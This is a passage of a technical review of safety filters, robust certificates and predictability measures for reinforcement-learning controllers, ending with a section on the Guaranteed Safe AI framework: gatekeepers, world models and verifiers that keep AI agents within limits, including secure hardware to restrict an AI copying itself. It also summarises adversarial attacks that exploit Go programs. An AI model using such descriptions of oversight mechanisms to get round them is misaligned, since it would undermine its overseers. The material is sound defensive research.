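With α = 1 per second, a robot 0.5 m from an obstacle may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the policy outputs a velocity of 2 m/s towards the obstacle, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. The training reward also penalises the policy for outputting unsafe velocities and for the size of each correction.

Yang and colleagues tested policies in 1,000 random environments with obstacles. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

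| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone came to rely on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures at all, because the filter had shielded it from the consequences of its proposed actions during training. This can happen in the doubling system if the training cost penalises only states with |x| > 1. The policy u = 0 then incurs no penalty while a filter is active, but without one the state doubles at every step.

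The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in the unfiltered policies. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference of eight environments in a thousand, which could be due to chance. The gap was larger with random disturbances to the motion, where the success rate was 91.7% for policies trained with the filter and 87.6% for those trained without it. The filter more clearly helped by preventing violations during training.

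Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in this way and ran it without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when the commanded velocity pointed at them, and it climbed stairs with 0.3 m risers, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. Without the filter, this behavior has no formal guarantee, because their theorem covers a point robot that executes the filtered velocity. For that robot, the theorem bounds how far the finite time step can let h fall below zero. Guaranteeing the humanoid's safety would require proving that the network's own actions satisfy the barrier condition at every relevant state, which is the verification problem that filters were meant to avoid.

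### Filters learned without a model

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter itself. For a linear system with linear limits, a predictive filter is a quadratic program whose constraints have the form

Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0,

where y is the list of planned actions. An engineer normally calculates H, W and b from the model. Yin and colleagues learn them by reinforcement learning, with penalties for violations and for unnecessary corrections, and about ten iterations of a solver are enough to run the result.

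They compared it with a predictive filter based on a linearised model and with an ordinary network trained as a filter. The table gives the percentage of time steps on which a cart-pole system broke its limits when random noise disturbed the proposed actions. Each entry covers 100 runs.

| Task and noise level | No filter | Predictive filter | Ordinary network | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
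| Balancing, 5 | 78.67% | 0% | 7.37% | 0% |
| Balancing, 8 | 85.31% | No solution | 9.56% | 0% |
| Tracking, 5 | 23.31% | 68.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Tracking, 8 | 97.33% | No solution | 0.67% | 0% |

In one case, the predictive filter led to more violations than no filter. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon. However, with an exact model and an invariant terminal set, a short horizon only makes the filter more cautious, so the linearised model is a more likely cause. The predictive filter also failed on a linear system under heavy noise, which suggests a problem with its setup or solver.

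The learned filter is still a quadratic program, which makes a safety proof possible. The proof must show that, from any state in S and for any proposed action, the filter's output keeps the system in S. The program's optimality conditions reduce this to a single polynomial optimisation problem, though a difficult one. The proof requires the exact linear dynamics and a solver that runs to convergence, so only the training is model-free. It does not apply to the nonlinear cart and pole, where the evidence for safety is that no violations were observed.

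### Flight tests

The best-known flights of learned policies under run-time assurance, the aerospace term for such supervision, were on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company trained agents for this aircraft by reinforcement learning in simulated dogfights. In September 2023 an AI agent flew it against a human pilot in a real F-16. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a system of "safety trips" from the 1990s monitored more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

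A trip ends the test, whereas a filter based on control barrier functions lets the flight continue at the limit. Singletary and colleagues flew such a filter on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot proposing the actions. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and computes h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then applies

u = (1 - λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = exp(-β·max(0, h)).

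Far from the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1. The proof requires continuous time, because in discrete time the state can jump over the edge. For example, in the doubling system with the clipped halving policy as backup and β = 5, the filter changes a proposed action of 0 at x = 0.9 to -0.61, and the next state is 1.19, which is unrecoverable.

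In 14 test scenarios, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross a virtual fence. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than in the model. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ fluctuated. A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a bad policy, since the theorem does not depend on where the proposed actions come from. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies a related filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A.

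Simpler safeguards do not prevent all unsafe behaviour. In July 2023, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning flew the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. The aircraft clipped each command to a fixed range and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, analysed this system on the assumption that the agent could do anything at any time. They found that clipping could not prevent dangerous combinations of commands or oscillations that grow over time. The limit |u| ≤ 1 in the doubling system is the same kind of safeguard, and it does not stop the state from growing when u = 0.

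In 2026, a network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the orientation of a small satellite in orbit. AFRL (2026) ran its run-time guardrails in "shadow mode" to learn how they would respond to the network.

### Model error, sensor error and missing corrections

With a filter, engineers must verify the model instead of the policy, and the filter often acts at the edge of the safe set, where model errors matter most. If the true factor in the doubling system is 2.1, the correction of -0.8 at x = 0.9 leads to 1.09 instead of 1. With that factor, no policy can recover a state above 0.909, so the system cannot be recovered after this single correction. A robust filter treats the model error as a disturbance w. With |w| ≤ 0.1, it keeps |x| ≤ 0.9 by requiring |2x + u| ≤ 0.8. At x = 0.9 it returns -1, which leads to 0.89 under the true dynamics. This works only if the engineer's bound on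 the error is correct. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported some differences between the early AI flights of the X-62A and the simulations.

Sensor errors have the same effect. If the state is 0.9 but the sensor reads 0.85, the filter returns -0.7 and the state moves to 1.1. A filter that allows for errors of up to 0.05 would choose an action that is safe for every state between 0.8 and 0.9. It would therefore return -0.8, even if the true state were 0.8 and -0.6 would be enough.

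After an unexpected disturbance, there may be no safe action. Constraints that can each be met alone can also conflict, as when a car cannot both stay in its lane and avoid a pedestrian. The optimisation problem then has no solution, but the controller must still output an action. Engineers often add slack variables, which allow violations but penalise them heavily. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems a large enough penalty leaves the solution unchanged whenever the original constraints can be met. In the doubling system at x = 1.05, a filter with slack returns -1, the best action available, but the state still moves to 1.1 and keeps growing.

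## How far a trained policy's behaviour can be predicted

A safety filter keeps the state within limits but leaves the policy free inside them, and what the system does there may be impossible to forecast. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give an example with a single number s as the state. The dynamics are s_next = (1 - s)·u, and the policy u = θs turns them into

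s_next = θ·s·(1 - s).

This is the logistic map, a standard example in the study of chaos. Since s(1 - s) is never above 1/4, the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant for every θ between 0 and 4. At θ = 2.5, every start strictly between 0 and 1 leads to 0.6. At θ = 4, two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 are still within 0.001 of each other after ten steps, but after twenty, one is at 0.94 and the other at 0.03. No randomness enters at any point. Chaos first appears at a θ of about 3.57. (Wang and colleagues put it at 3.3, where the state in fact alternates between two values.)

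### Exponents, Lipschitz constants and entropy rates

The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. It shares only its name with Lyapunov functions. For two trajectories x and y that start extremely close together,

λ = limit of (1/k)·ln( |x_k - y_k| / |x_0 - y_0| ) as k grows.

A system with several state variables has several exponents, and the largest determines how fast a typical error grows. Under the halving policy, the exponent is ln 0.5 = -0.69. For the logistic map at θ = 4, it is ln 2 = 0.69, so errors double at each step on average. The doubling system with u = 0 has the same exponent, but its state grows without bound, so proving that a state stays bounded requires a separate argument.

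If the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive, an initial error e grows to a tolerance E in about ln(E/e)/λ steps. At λ = 0.69, an error of one millionth reaches 0.1 after 17 steps, and a sensor a thousand times more precise adds only ten steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. That horizon is too short for a precise sensor, because errors grow only by a factor of about 2.7 in that time.

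The Lipschitz constant L of a closed loop is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states in a region. In a contraction, L is below 1. The Lyapunov exponent is at most ln L, but it is often much lower. For example, the logistic map at θ = 2.5 has L = 2.5 and an exponent of -0.69. Networks with built-in gain bounds limit the policy's Lipschitz constant, but that isn't enough to limit the loop's. The doubling system, for instance, has a constant of 2 even under the policy u = 0, whose own constant is 0.

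The entropy rate measures how much new information each step brings to an observer. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, use Shannon's definition,

h = limit of H(x_0, x_1, …, x_T)/T as T grows,

where H is the average number of bits needed to describe the trajectory. The answer depends on what the observer sees. Someone who knows the exact state and the rule needs no new information about the logistic map, so h is 0. Someone who sees only whether s is above or below 0.5 gets a sequence that looks like fair coin tosses at θ = 4, so h is one bit per step.

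### Chaos in trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents on seven simulated tasks. They trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms: SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a dynamics model. They shifted each of 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked the separation between the original and shifted trajectories for 1,000 steps.

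Without control, the largest exponent was zero on every task. On the easy tasks, a point mass and a cart and pole, SAC and TD3 made it negative, while Dreamer made it slightly positive. On the harder tasks, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, all three algorithms made it positive, so the trained policies introduced a sensitivity to small changes that the uncontrolled systems lacked. In one example, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps.

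The reward may explain this difference. The easy tasks reward the policy for holding one fixed state, but a walking humanoid's reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. Many leg movements earn the same score, so nothing in the reward makes them converge.

Young and Pugeault call a control loop chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive and the sum of its exponents is negative. A negative sum means that small volumes of states shrink. The test is valid only if the state stays bounded. A linear system that multiplies one variable by 2 and another by 0.1 at each step meets both conditions without being chaotic, because its state grows without limit.

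*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) repeated the measurements with SAC and PPO. The exponents under SAC were 0.04 to 0.08 per step for a walker and 0.07 to 0.21 for a humanoid. Humanoid walking had an exponent of 0.19, at which a deviation of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in 48 steps. PPO's humanoid exponents were only about 0.01, but its policies scored less than 9% of the possible reward, and a robot's motion is also easy to predict when it has fallen over.

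### When chaos makes the training objective fractal

Sensitivity to the state also affects training, because a small change in the policy's weights separates trajectories in the same way. Wang and colleagues compare the rate of separation with the discount factor γ. If two policies differ by δ in one parameter, their states separate roughly like δ·e^(λk), so the discounted difference in cost at step k scales like δ·(γe^λ)^k. When γe^λ is below 1, these differences add up to a fixed multiple of δ, and the total cost J changes smoothly with the parameter.

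If λ is above -ln γ, the differences grow until the trajectories are as far apart as the bounded state space allows. That takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, by which time discounting has reduced the weight of a step to

γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, with α = -ln γ/λ.

J can then change by an amount proportional to δ^α, where α is less than 1. The ratio of this change to δ grows without limit as δ shrinks, so J may have no slope for an algorithm to follow. Its graph can be fractal, remaining jagged at every magnification. For the logistic map at θ = 4, α is less than 1 when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.99, α is 0.0145, and making δ a million times smaller reduces the bound on the change in J by only 18%. Discount factors near 1 favour stability, as the doubling system showed, but they make the objective rougher in a chaotic loop.

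The theorem limits how rough J can be, but J can be smoother than that limit. For example, a constant cost makes J flat whatever the dynamics. Wang and colleagues show that the limit can be reached with an example that starts exactly on an unstable equilibrium, where J has a single sharp point and there is no chaos. Their evidence for fractals is numerical. They sampled policies around a random neural network and measured how the spread in J grew with the spread in the weights. At γ = 0.9, they estimated α at about 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaos, and at almost exactly 1 for an ordinary pendulum.

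Training can succeed even when λ is above the threshold. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, and the SAC policies in *GIFT* had a λ of 4 to 20 times that, yet some scored more than 900 out of 1,000. SAC randomises its actions during training, which probably averages out much of the fine structure. The argument better explains why a small update can suddenly ruin a policy than why a policy might fail to learn at all.

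### Penalties on sensitivity

Young and Pugeault (2024) added a sensitivity penalty to Dreamer. Dreamer's model predicts three possible futures from the same state, and the penalty is the variance among them, much as set-based training penalises the spread of actions. The Lyapunov exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative on only one. The largest drop was from 0.169 to 0.065, for the standing walker, where reward fell by 1%. Across all tasks, the change in reward ranged from −8% to +11%, with only three training runs per task.

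*GIFT* instead fine-tunes a finished policy. It runs the policy from 128 starts, keeps the trajectory with the highest reward, and replaces the task's reward with

1/((κ·distance)² + 1),

where the distance is from the new observation to the next point on that trajectory and κ sets how quickly the reward falls off. Every observed variable now counts, including the ones that the original reward ignored. The table shows five of the six tasks, before and after fine-tuning.

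| Task | SAC: exponent | SAC: reward | PPO: exponent | PPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.066 → 0.005 | 976 → 974 | 0.046 → 0.053 | 961 → 904 |
| Walker, running | 0.084 → 0.011 | 759 → 735 | 0.107 → 0.064 | 656 → 635 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.065 → 0.006 | 937 → 962 | 0.012 → 0.004 | 84 → 13 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.192 → 0.003 | 920 → 940 | 0.012 → 0.005 | 28 → 4 |
| Humanoid, running | 0.206 → 0.004 | 282 → 346 | 0.010 → 0.006 | 12 → 8 |

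SAC's exponents fell by about a factor of ten, as Young and Pugeault report. They report the same reduction for PPO, but its exponents fell by a factor of three at most, and one rose. For humanoid walking under SAC, the time for a deviation of 0.0001 to grow to 1 rose from 48 steps to about 2,700, longer than the 1,000-step task.

All the exponents stayed positive, but the smallest ones may not indicate chaos. If two robots merely drift apart at a constant speed, an estimate over 1,000 steps still gives a positive exponent, ln(1000)/1000, about 0.007. No proof supports the method, and Young and Pugeault warn that convergence may be poor from starting states far from those used to choose the trajectory.

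### Penalties on entropy

Jarne Ornia and colleagues train the policy to maximise reward minus k times the entropy rate. They learn a dynamics model alongside the policy and penalise each action for uncertainty about the next state. For a finite model, they prove that some deterministic policy minimises this penalty and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. In a small grid world, their agent gave up 5% of its reward to switch off a randomly moving obstacle before setting out, while the standard agent tried to dodge it.

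They also tested the method with PPO on simulated robots. The table gives the average reward, with the entropy rate in brackets.

| Robot | k = 0 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,414 (-0.16) | 1,794 (-1.51) | 1,212 (-1.98) |
| Ant | 3,014 (0.52) | 3,185 (0.27) | 1,612 (-4.77) | 1,218 (-6.44) |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,192 (0.82) | 5,116 (0.27) | 5,687 (-0.37) | 4,463 (-0.97) |

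Rewards varied by more than 1,000 points between runs in most cases, so the small gains are weak evidence of improvement. The losses at k = 0.5 are clearer, at about 60% for the walker and the ant. The ant seems to have become predictable largely by moving very little. Its task normally gives one point per step for staying upright, and it stayed up for 986 steps on average, which accounts for most of its 1,218 points.

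The negative values arise because these robots have continuous states. The simulators are also deterministic, so with a deterministic policy the true uncertainty about the next state is zero. The figures instead measure the logarithm of the learned model's squared prediction error, and the ant's typical error fell about thirtyfold. The model's error is a reasonable stand-in for that of an observer who has learned from watching the robot, but it depends on the model as well as the control loop.

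On a simulated highway, the penalised agents drove about 10% slower and stopped overtaking. In a roundabout, they kept a constant high speed to get through quickly, which shows that predictable driving doesn't have to be cautious.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalises actions that a network cannot predict from the previous action and the states before and after. Over 20 runs per task, average scores were higher than SAC's on all six tasks, for example 479 against 317 for a walking humanoid and 972 against 962 for a walker. The motion was also more regular, and its recordings compressed into smaller files. But the weight on the penalty was tiny. Increasing it a hundredfold halved the file size for the walker, but the paper gives no measurement of the effect on reward.

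The penalty can also miss unpredictable behaviour, because it uses the state after the action, which a forecaster does not know. In the doubling system, u = x_next - 2x, so anyone who knows both states can calculate the action exactly, however erratic the policy is.

### Policies that use little information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit how many bits the policy may take from its observations. A network compresses each state into a code z, and a second network predicts the next z from the current one and the action. The policy pays only for the information that the prediction missed,

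cost = log φ(z_next | x_next) - log m(z_next | z, u),

where φ and m are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the new code. The policy can save bits by improving its predictions or by avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In a driving task, policies with tight limits overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front.

Limited to 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walker reached a return of 3,562, while the best competing method reached 1,978 under the same limit. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies using few bits often receive less reward, and consider this limitation "likely irreconcilable". When Jarne Ornia and colleagues tightened the limit from 5 bits to 2, a simulated ant lost 63% of its reward and a half-cheetah lost 15%, while a one-legged hopper showed no clear loss.

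Some systems cannot be stabilised if the policy receives too little information about the state at each step. In the doubling system, uncertainty about the state doubles at every step and one bit can at best halve it, so a policy that receives less than one bit per step cannot keep the state bounded.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that a policy that stops observing altogether and relies on its predictions loses at most R·√(C/2) of its return. Here R is the highest possible return and C is the information the policy uses per episode, measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. The bound is informative only if C is below 2, and a policy using 0.3 bits per observation exceeds that after about ten observations. In their experiments, the policies nevertheless handled missing observations better than the alternatives did.

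### Go programs and the limits of an average score

Go programs far stronger than any human can still fail in unpredicted ways. Researchers trained an opponent specifically against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, and the opponent won 97% of its games by steering KataGo into blunders that amateurs can learn to avoid. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defences.

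KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training, that attacker won 92% of games. Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat almost all the attacks it had seen, yet a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games. The attack became less effective when the defender searched further ahead. Replacing the network with a different architecture did not remove the weakness either.

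A win rate is an average over the positions that ordinary opponents produce. The earlier 3/n rule does not apply when an opponent chooses the positions, so even a million wins against ordinary players would not have bounded the risk of losing to such an opponent.

Most robots have no such opponent, and the Go results give no failure rate for them. But even without an opponent, a chaotic control loop can turn a tiny disturbance into a bad run. Young and Pugeault found that a walker policy with a high average reward earned much less total reward after some small shifts in its starting state. An average over many starts is therefore good evidence about the next ordinary run, but poor evidence about how bad the worst run could be.

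### Which kind of predictability a user needs

Someone who has to keep clear of a machine needs to know where it can go. A Lyapunov proof gives this as an invariant set. If the proof covers every disturbance up to a given size, it also covers any that an adversary chooses within that size.

An engineer who wants a simulation to match the real run needs low sensitivity. Exponential stability guarantees this in the long run, since all trajectories in the region of attraction converge to the same equilibrium and the exponent is negative, but errors can grow before they shrink. In the doubling system with the clipped halving policy, trajectories that start at 0.99 and 0.991 reach 0.36 and 0.424 after six steps, so the gap between them grows 64-fold before it begins to shrink. Contraction rules out such growth. A walking robot has no equilibrium to settle at, so the engineer needs a proof about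 its gait or a measured exponent.

A person working beside the machine needs to anticipate its next action, and a stability proof does not help with that. The earlier policy that sends x to either 0.8x or -0.8x is stable, but an observer who finds both outcomes equally likely lacks one bit of information at every step. Predictable actions do not imply stability either, since the policy u = 0 always takes the same action and is unstable.

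## When the dynamics model is wrong or missing

The policy u = -1.5x keeps the doubling system stable only if the true growth factor, a, is between 0.5 and 2.5, as calculated earlier. The system is x_next = ax + u, so the closed loop is x_next = (a - 1.5)x. A real machine's growth factor can leave this range when the machine picks up a load or a part wears out.

### One certificate for a whole set of models

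An engineer who does not know a exactly can still prove stability for every value in an interval. With V = x², one step multiplies V by (a - 1.5)², which is below 1 for every a between 0.5 and 2.5. If a stays within a closed interval inside this range, the loop converges even if a changes at every step, because the same V works for every value in the interval.

With several state variables, checking each model separately is not enough to cover such changes. Suppose the state is a pair (p, q) and the closed loop follows one of two rules:

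(p, q) → (2q, 0) or (p, q) → (0, 2p).

Each rule alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the rules alternate, (0, 1) goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 4), so the state grows fourfold every two steps. A robust certificate excludes this growth by requiring a single function V to decrease under every model in the set.

One way to get such a certificate is to leave a margin. If V falls by at least m at every relevant state, and V changes by at most K per unit of distance, then V still falls as long as the model's prediction of the next state is off by less than m/K. The earlier Lyapunov-barrier certificate for the clipped policy, V = |x| with starting states |x| ≤ 0.9 and target |x| ≤ 0.1, has m = 0.05 and K = 1, so it remains valid for any prediction error below 0.05 per step. An error of e in the growth factor moves the next state by at most 0.9e, so the certificate covers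 factors from about 1.945 to 2.055. The policy works for factors up to 2.11, so the margin test is conservative. Multiplying V by ten would not widen this range, because m and K would both grow tenfold.

Dissipativity gives a more flexible test. Let w stand for everything that the model leaves out. A function V proves dissipativity if, for every x and w,

V(x_next) - V(x) ≤ γ²w² - x².

For the halving loop with an error term, x_next = 0.5x + w, this inequality holds with V = 2x² and γ = 2, because the left side minus the right side is -0.5(x - 2w)², which is never positive. Suppose w comes from an error in the growth factor, so that w = ex with |e| ≤ m. Then w² ≤ m²x², a quadratic constraint, and V falls at every nonzero state as long as m is below 0.5. The loop is therefore certified stable for all growth factors between 1.5 and 2.5. Like the small-gain theorem, the test uses only a bound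 on the error's size and not its sign, so it misses the stable factors between 0.5 and 1.5, but it also covers errors that are nonlinear or change over time.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a policy and a dissipativity certificate together, using counterexamples to the robust condition. They then use α,β-CROWN to check the result on the nonlinear dynamics. They reserve quadratic constraints for uncertainties that a few unknown parameters cannot describe, which avoids some of the conservatism seen in the example. In simulation, the certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a comparison method they derived using linear matrix inequalities.

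A set wide enough for the worst conditions makes the controller cautious all the time. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) narrows the set during operation. Its barrier function uses a network to learn disturbances such as wind or a changed payload, and a statistical method called conformal prediction to bound the network's remaining error. In its basic form, conformal prediction sorts past errors and takes one of the largest as the bound, for example the 95th smallest of 99. The next error then has at least a 95% probability of staying below the bound, provided it comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

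A sudden gust violates that condition, so Pan and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the trajectory change smoothly enough. Under this assumption, their safety guarantee holds with a bounded probability. More accurate predictions enlarge the safe set. In the doubling system with |u| ≤ 1, reducing the error bound from 0.1 to 0.02 extends the safe set from |x| ≤ 0.9 to |x| ≤ 0.98.

### Designing a controller from measurements

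For linear systems, an engineer can skip the model and compute a stabilising controller from recorded data. Suppose someone has recorded two steps of the doubling system, both starting at x = 1. The action u = 0 led to 2, and the action u = 1 led to 3. To find out what u = -kx would do, add the two records with weights 1 + k and -k:

- state: (1 + k)·1 - k·1 = 1
- action: (1 + k)·0 - k·1 = -k
- next state: (1 + k)·2 - k·3 = 2 - k

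The combined record is equivalent to one step from x = 1 under the policy u = -kx, although nobody has tried that policy or estimated the growth factor. The loop is stable if 2 - k is between -1 and 1. With more state variables, finding suitable weights means solving a linear matrix inequality. Schoellig and colleagues describe how data-driven predictive control uses the same idea for planning, with recorded trajectories in place of a dynamics model.

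The data must be varied enough that the data matrix has full rank. If both records came from the policy u = -1.5x, every combination of them would also follow u = -1.5x, and the engineer could learn nothing about other gains.

With measurement errors, the data give a set of possible answers instead of one. If each recorded next state may be off by up to ε, the multiplier 2 - k is uncertain by (1 + 2k)·ε. The halving policy is therefore guaranteed to be stable only for ε below 0.125, while u = -2x is guaranteed to be stable for ε below 0.2. The more robust gain, 2, differs from the optimal gain for the earlier cost, 1.62.

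Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, extend data-based design to neural policies. They call their method indirect because it first identifies a model and then designs a controller for it. The engineer supplies a list Z of functions that may appear in the dynamics, such as x, sin x and u, and the data determine their coefficients A in

rate of change of x = A·Z(x, u).

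If the measurements are exact and varied enough, A equals the matrix of measured rates times a right inverse of the matrix of Z values. The policy and V then go through the usual loop of training and searching for counterexamples. A satisfiability solver proves the Lyapunov conditions outside a small ball around the target, and a linearisation covers the inside of the ball.

If the measurements contain errors, many matrices A fit the data, and the robust version requires V to fall for all of them. Some earlier direct methods for nonlinear systems require the linear part of the dynamics to be stabilisable on its own. Hu and colleagues avoid this condition because their networks work with the full nonlinear dynamics.

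A function missing from the list Z can invalidate the proof, but extra functions do no harm if the data are rich enough. Suppose the true system is x_next = 2x + u + 0.5x³, but an engineer lists only x and u and takes measurements near x = 0.1. The cubic term adds just 0.0005 there, which looks like noise. The resulting linear model implies that the halving policy converges from every state, but the real loop, x_next = 0.5x + 0.5x³, diverges from every state with |x| > 1. Methods based on Taylor expansions don't need such a list because they bound the terms they leave out, but the bound grows with distance from the expansion point, so their guarantees are local.

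### Randomised simulation

Walking robots have many joints, and their feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground, which makes their dynamics hard to identify and even harder to verify. Engineers usually train policies for these robots in a simulator and vary its parameters from run to run. For example, one simulated robot may be heavy and have slippery feet, while the next is light and has weak motors. This technique, called domain randomisation, favours policies that work across the whole range of parameters. Engineers hope that the real robot will behave like one of the simulated ones.

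Success on many simulated robots is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it. Suppose a simulator draws the growth factor in the doubling system at random between 1.5 and 2.5, and the halving policy converges in all 1,000 runs. The 3/n rule then bounds the failure rate only for factors drawn the same way. The policy would still fail every time on a real machine whose factor is 2.6.

A proof can need far fewer runs if the engineer knows how the loop depends on the parameter. When the factor a is 1.5, the halving policy takes any state to zero in one step. The multiplier a - 1.5 changes by exactly 1 per unit of a, so this single case proves stability for every factor between 0.5 and 2.5. Such a bound is hard to derive for a walking robot because a small change in friction can decide whether a foot slips.

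Varying the parameters also cannot reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the real doubling system applies each action one step late, so that

x_(k+1) = a·x_k - 1.5x_(k-1).

The two roots of the corresponding quadratic equation multiply to 1.5, so at least one has magnitude greater than 1. The loop is therefore unstable for every a, and randomising a would not have revealed this to the engineer. At a = 2, the state oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 22% per step. Randomising the delay would have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to think of doing so.

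A very wide range is also a problem for a policy u = -kx, which is stable only for factors between k - 1 and k + 1, so no single gain k covers a range wider than 2. A policy with memory can do better by computing the factor from the previous step, as (x_next - u)/x. Many policies for walking robots therefore take recent observations and actions as input. Humanoid experiments by Olkin and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues show that a policy can transfer from simulation to hardware, but no theorem covered that transfer.

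### Guaranteed safe AI

For some agents, nobody can write even a roughly accurate simulator. A language model agent, for example, can run programs, send messages or buy things. The state of its closed loop includes files, websites and the people who read its messages, and the dynamics include what those people do next. The loop also usually has no equilibrium, since users want the agent to finish varied tasks instead of holding a fixed state.

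David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should aim for quantitative safety guarantees for such systems. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

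In the doubling system, the world model could be x_next = ax + u with a between 1.5 and 2.5, the specification could be |x| ≤ 1, and the verifier could show that the halving policy never increases |x|. The framework generalises the methods of the earlier sections. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two of the paper's co-authors, describes the framework's aim as making AI so safe that people no longer need to worry about it.

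Projects based on this approach have started with limited applications. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that people and frontier AI would build together. The gatekeeper would model the consequences of an agent's actions in one application and keep the agent within agreed limits, much like a safety filter. *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications* (Miyazono) presents the work of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, which uses the architecture to develop narrow AI systems that produce intermediate outputs people or programs can verify.

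Checking outputs or actions removes the need to prove anything about the language model itself. The reachability tools in the 2026 competition handled networks of about a thousand neurons at most, while language models have billions of parameters. The guarantee then depends on the world model and the specification, and critics expect the approach to fail there.

A commenter in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers Dalrymple's plan for the world model "very likely to be totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". The plan calls for a model that people can interpret and that predicts the world as well as the AI does. But a capable agent may find a consequence that a weaker model misses, so a model much less capable than the agent cannot certify everything the agent might do. The commenter still considers the idea a reasonable long shot.

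A world model can be vague and still support a guarantee if it includes the true behavior, but allowing for too many possibilities can make a guarantee impossible. An engineer who doesn't know how a person will answer a message can allow for every answer, just as a robust certificate allows for every growth factor in a range. But if the factor in the doubling system can take any value from 0 to 2.5 at each step, the possible next states from x span a range of width 2.5|x|, whatever the action. At least one of them is 1.25|x| or more from zero, so no policy can guarantee that the state stays bounded. A verifier that allows for every possible human response would similarly reject many useful agents.

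Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, argues for a narrower goal. He wants engineers to model systems in formal languages such as Lean and prove that a specified class of adversaries cannot break specified safety criteria, for example by extracting a cryptographic key. He expects AI to make such proofs quick and easy to produce, which looks reasonable because AI systems are now good at formal proofs. He suggests applying the proofs first to the hardware that AI runs on, because secure hardware could limit how much computing power an AI system gets and whether it can copy itself. But easier proofs do not make a world model accurate, so they help most where engineers designed the system and know its rules, as with software and digital circuits.

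Specifying what the policy must do is a separate problem. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on measured quantities over time. In the doubling system, an engineer could require |x| ≤ 1 at all times and |x| ≤ 0.1 at some point within the first five steps. The logic also gives a score for how far a trajectory is from violating the requirement. But every formula has to use numbers that someone can calculate from the state, such as position or speed, and nobody has a comparable formula for whether a message misleads its reader.

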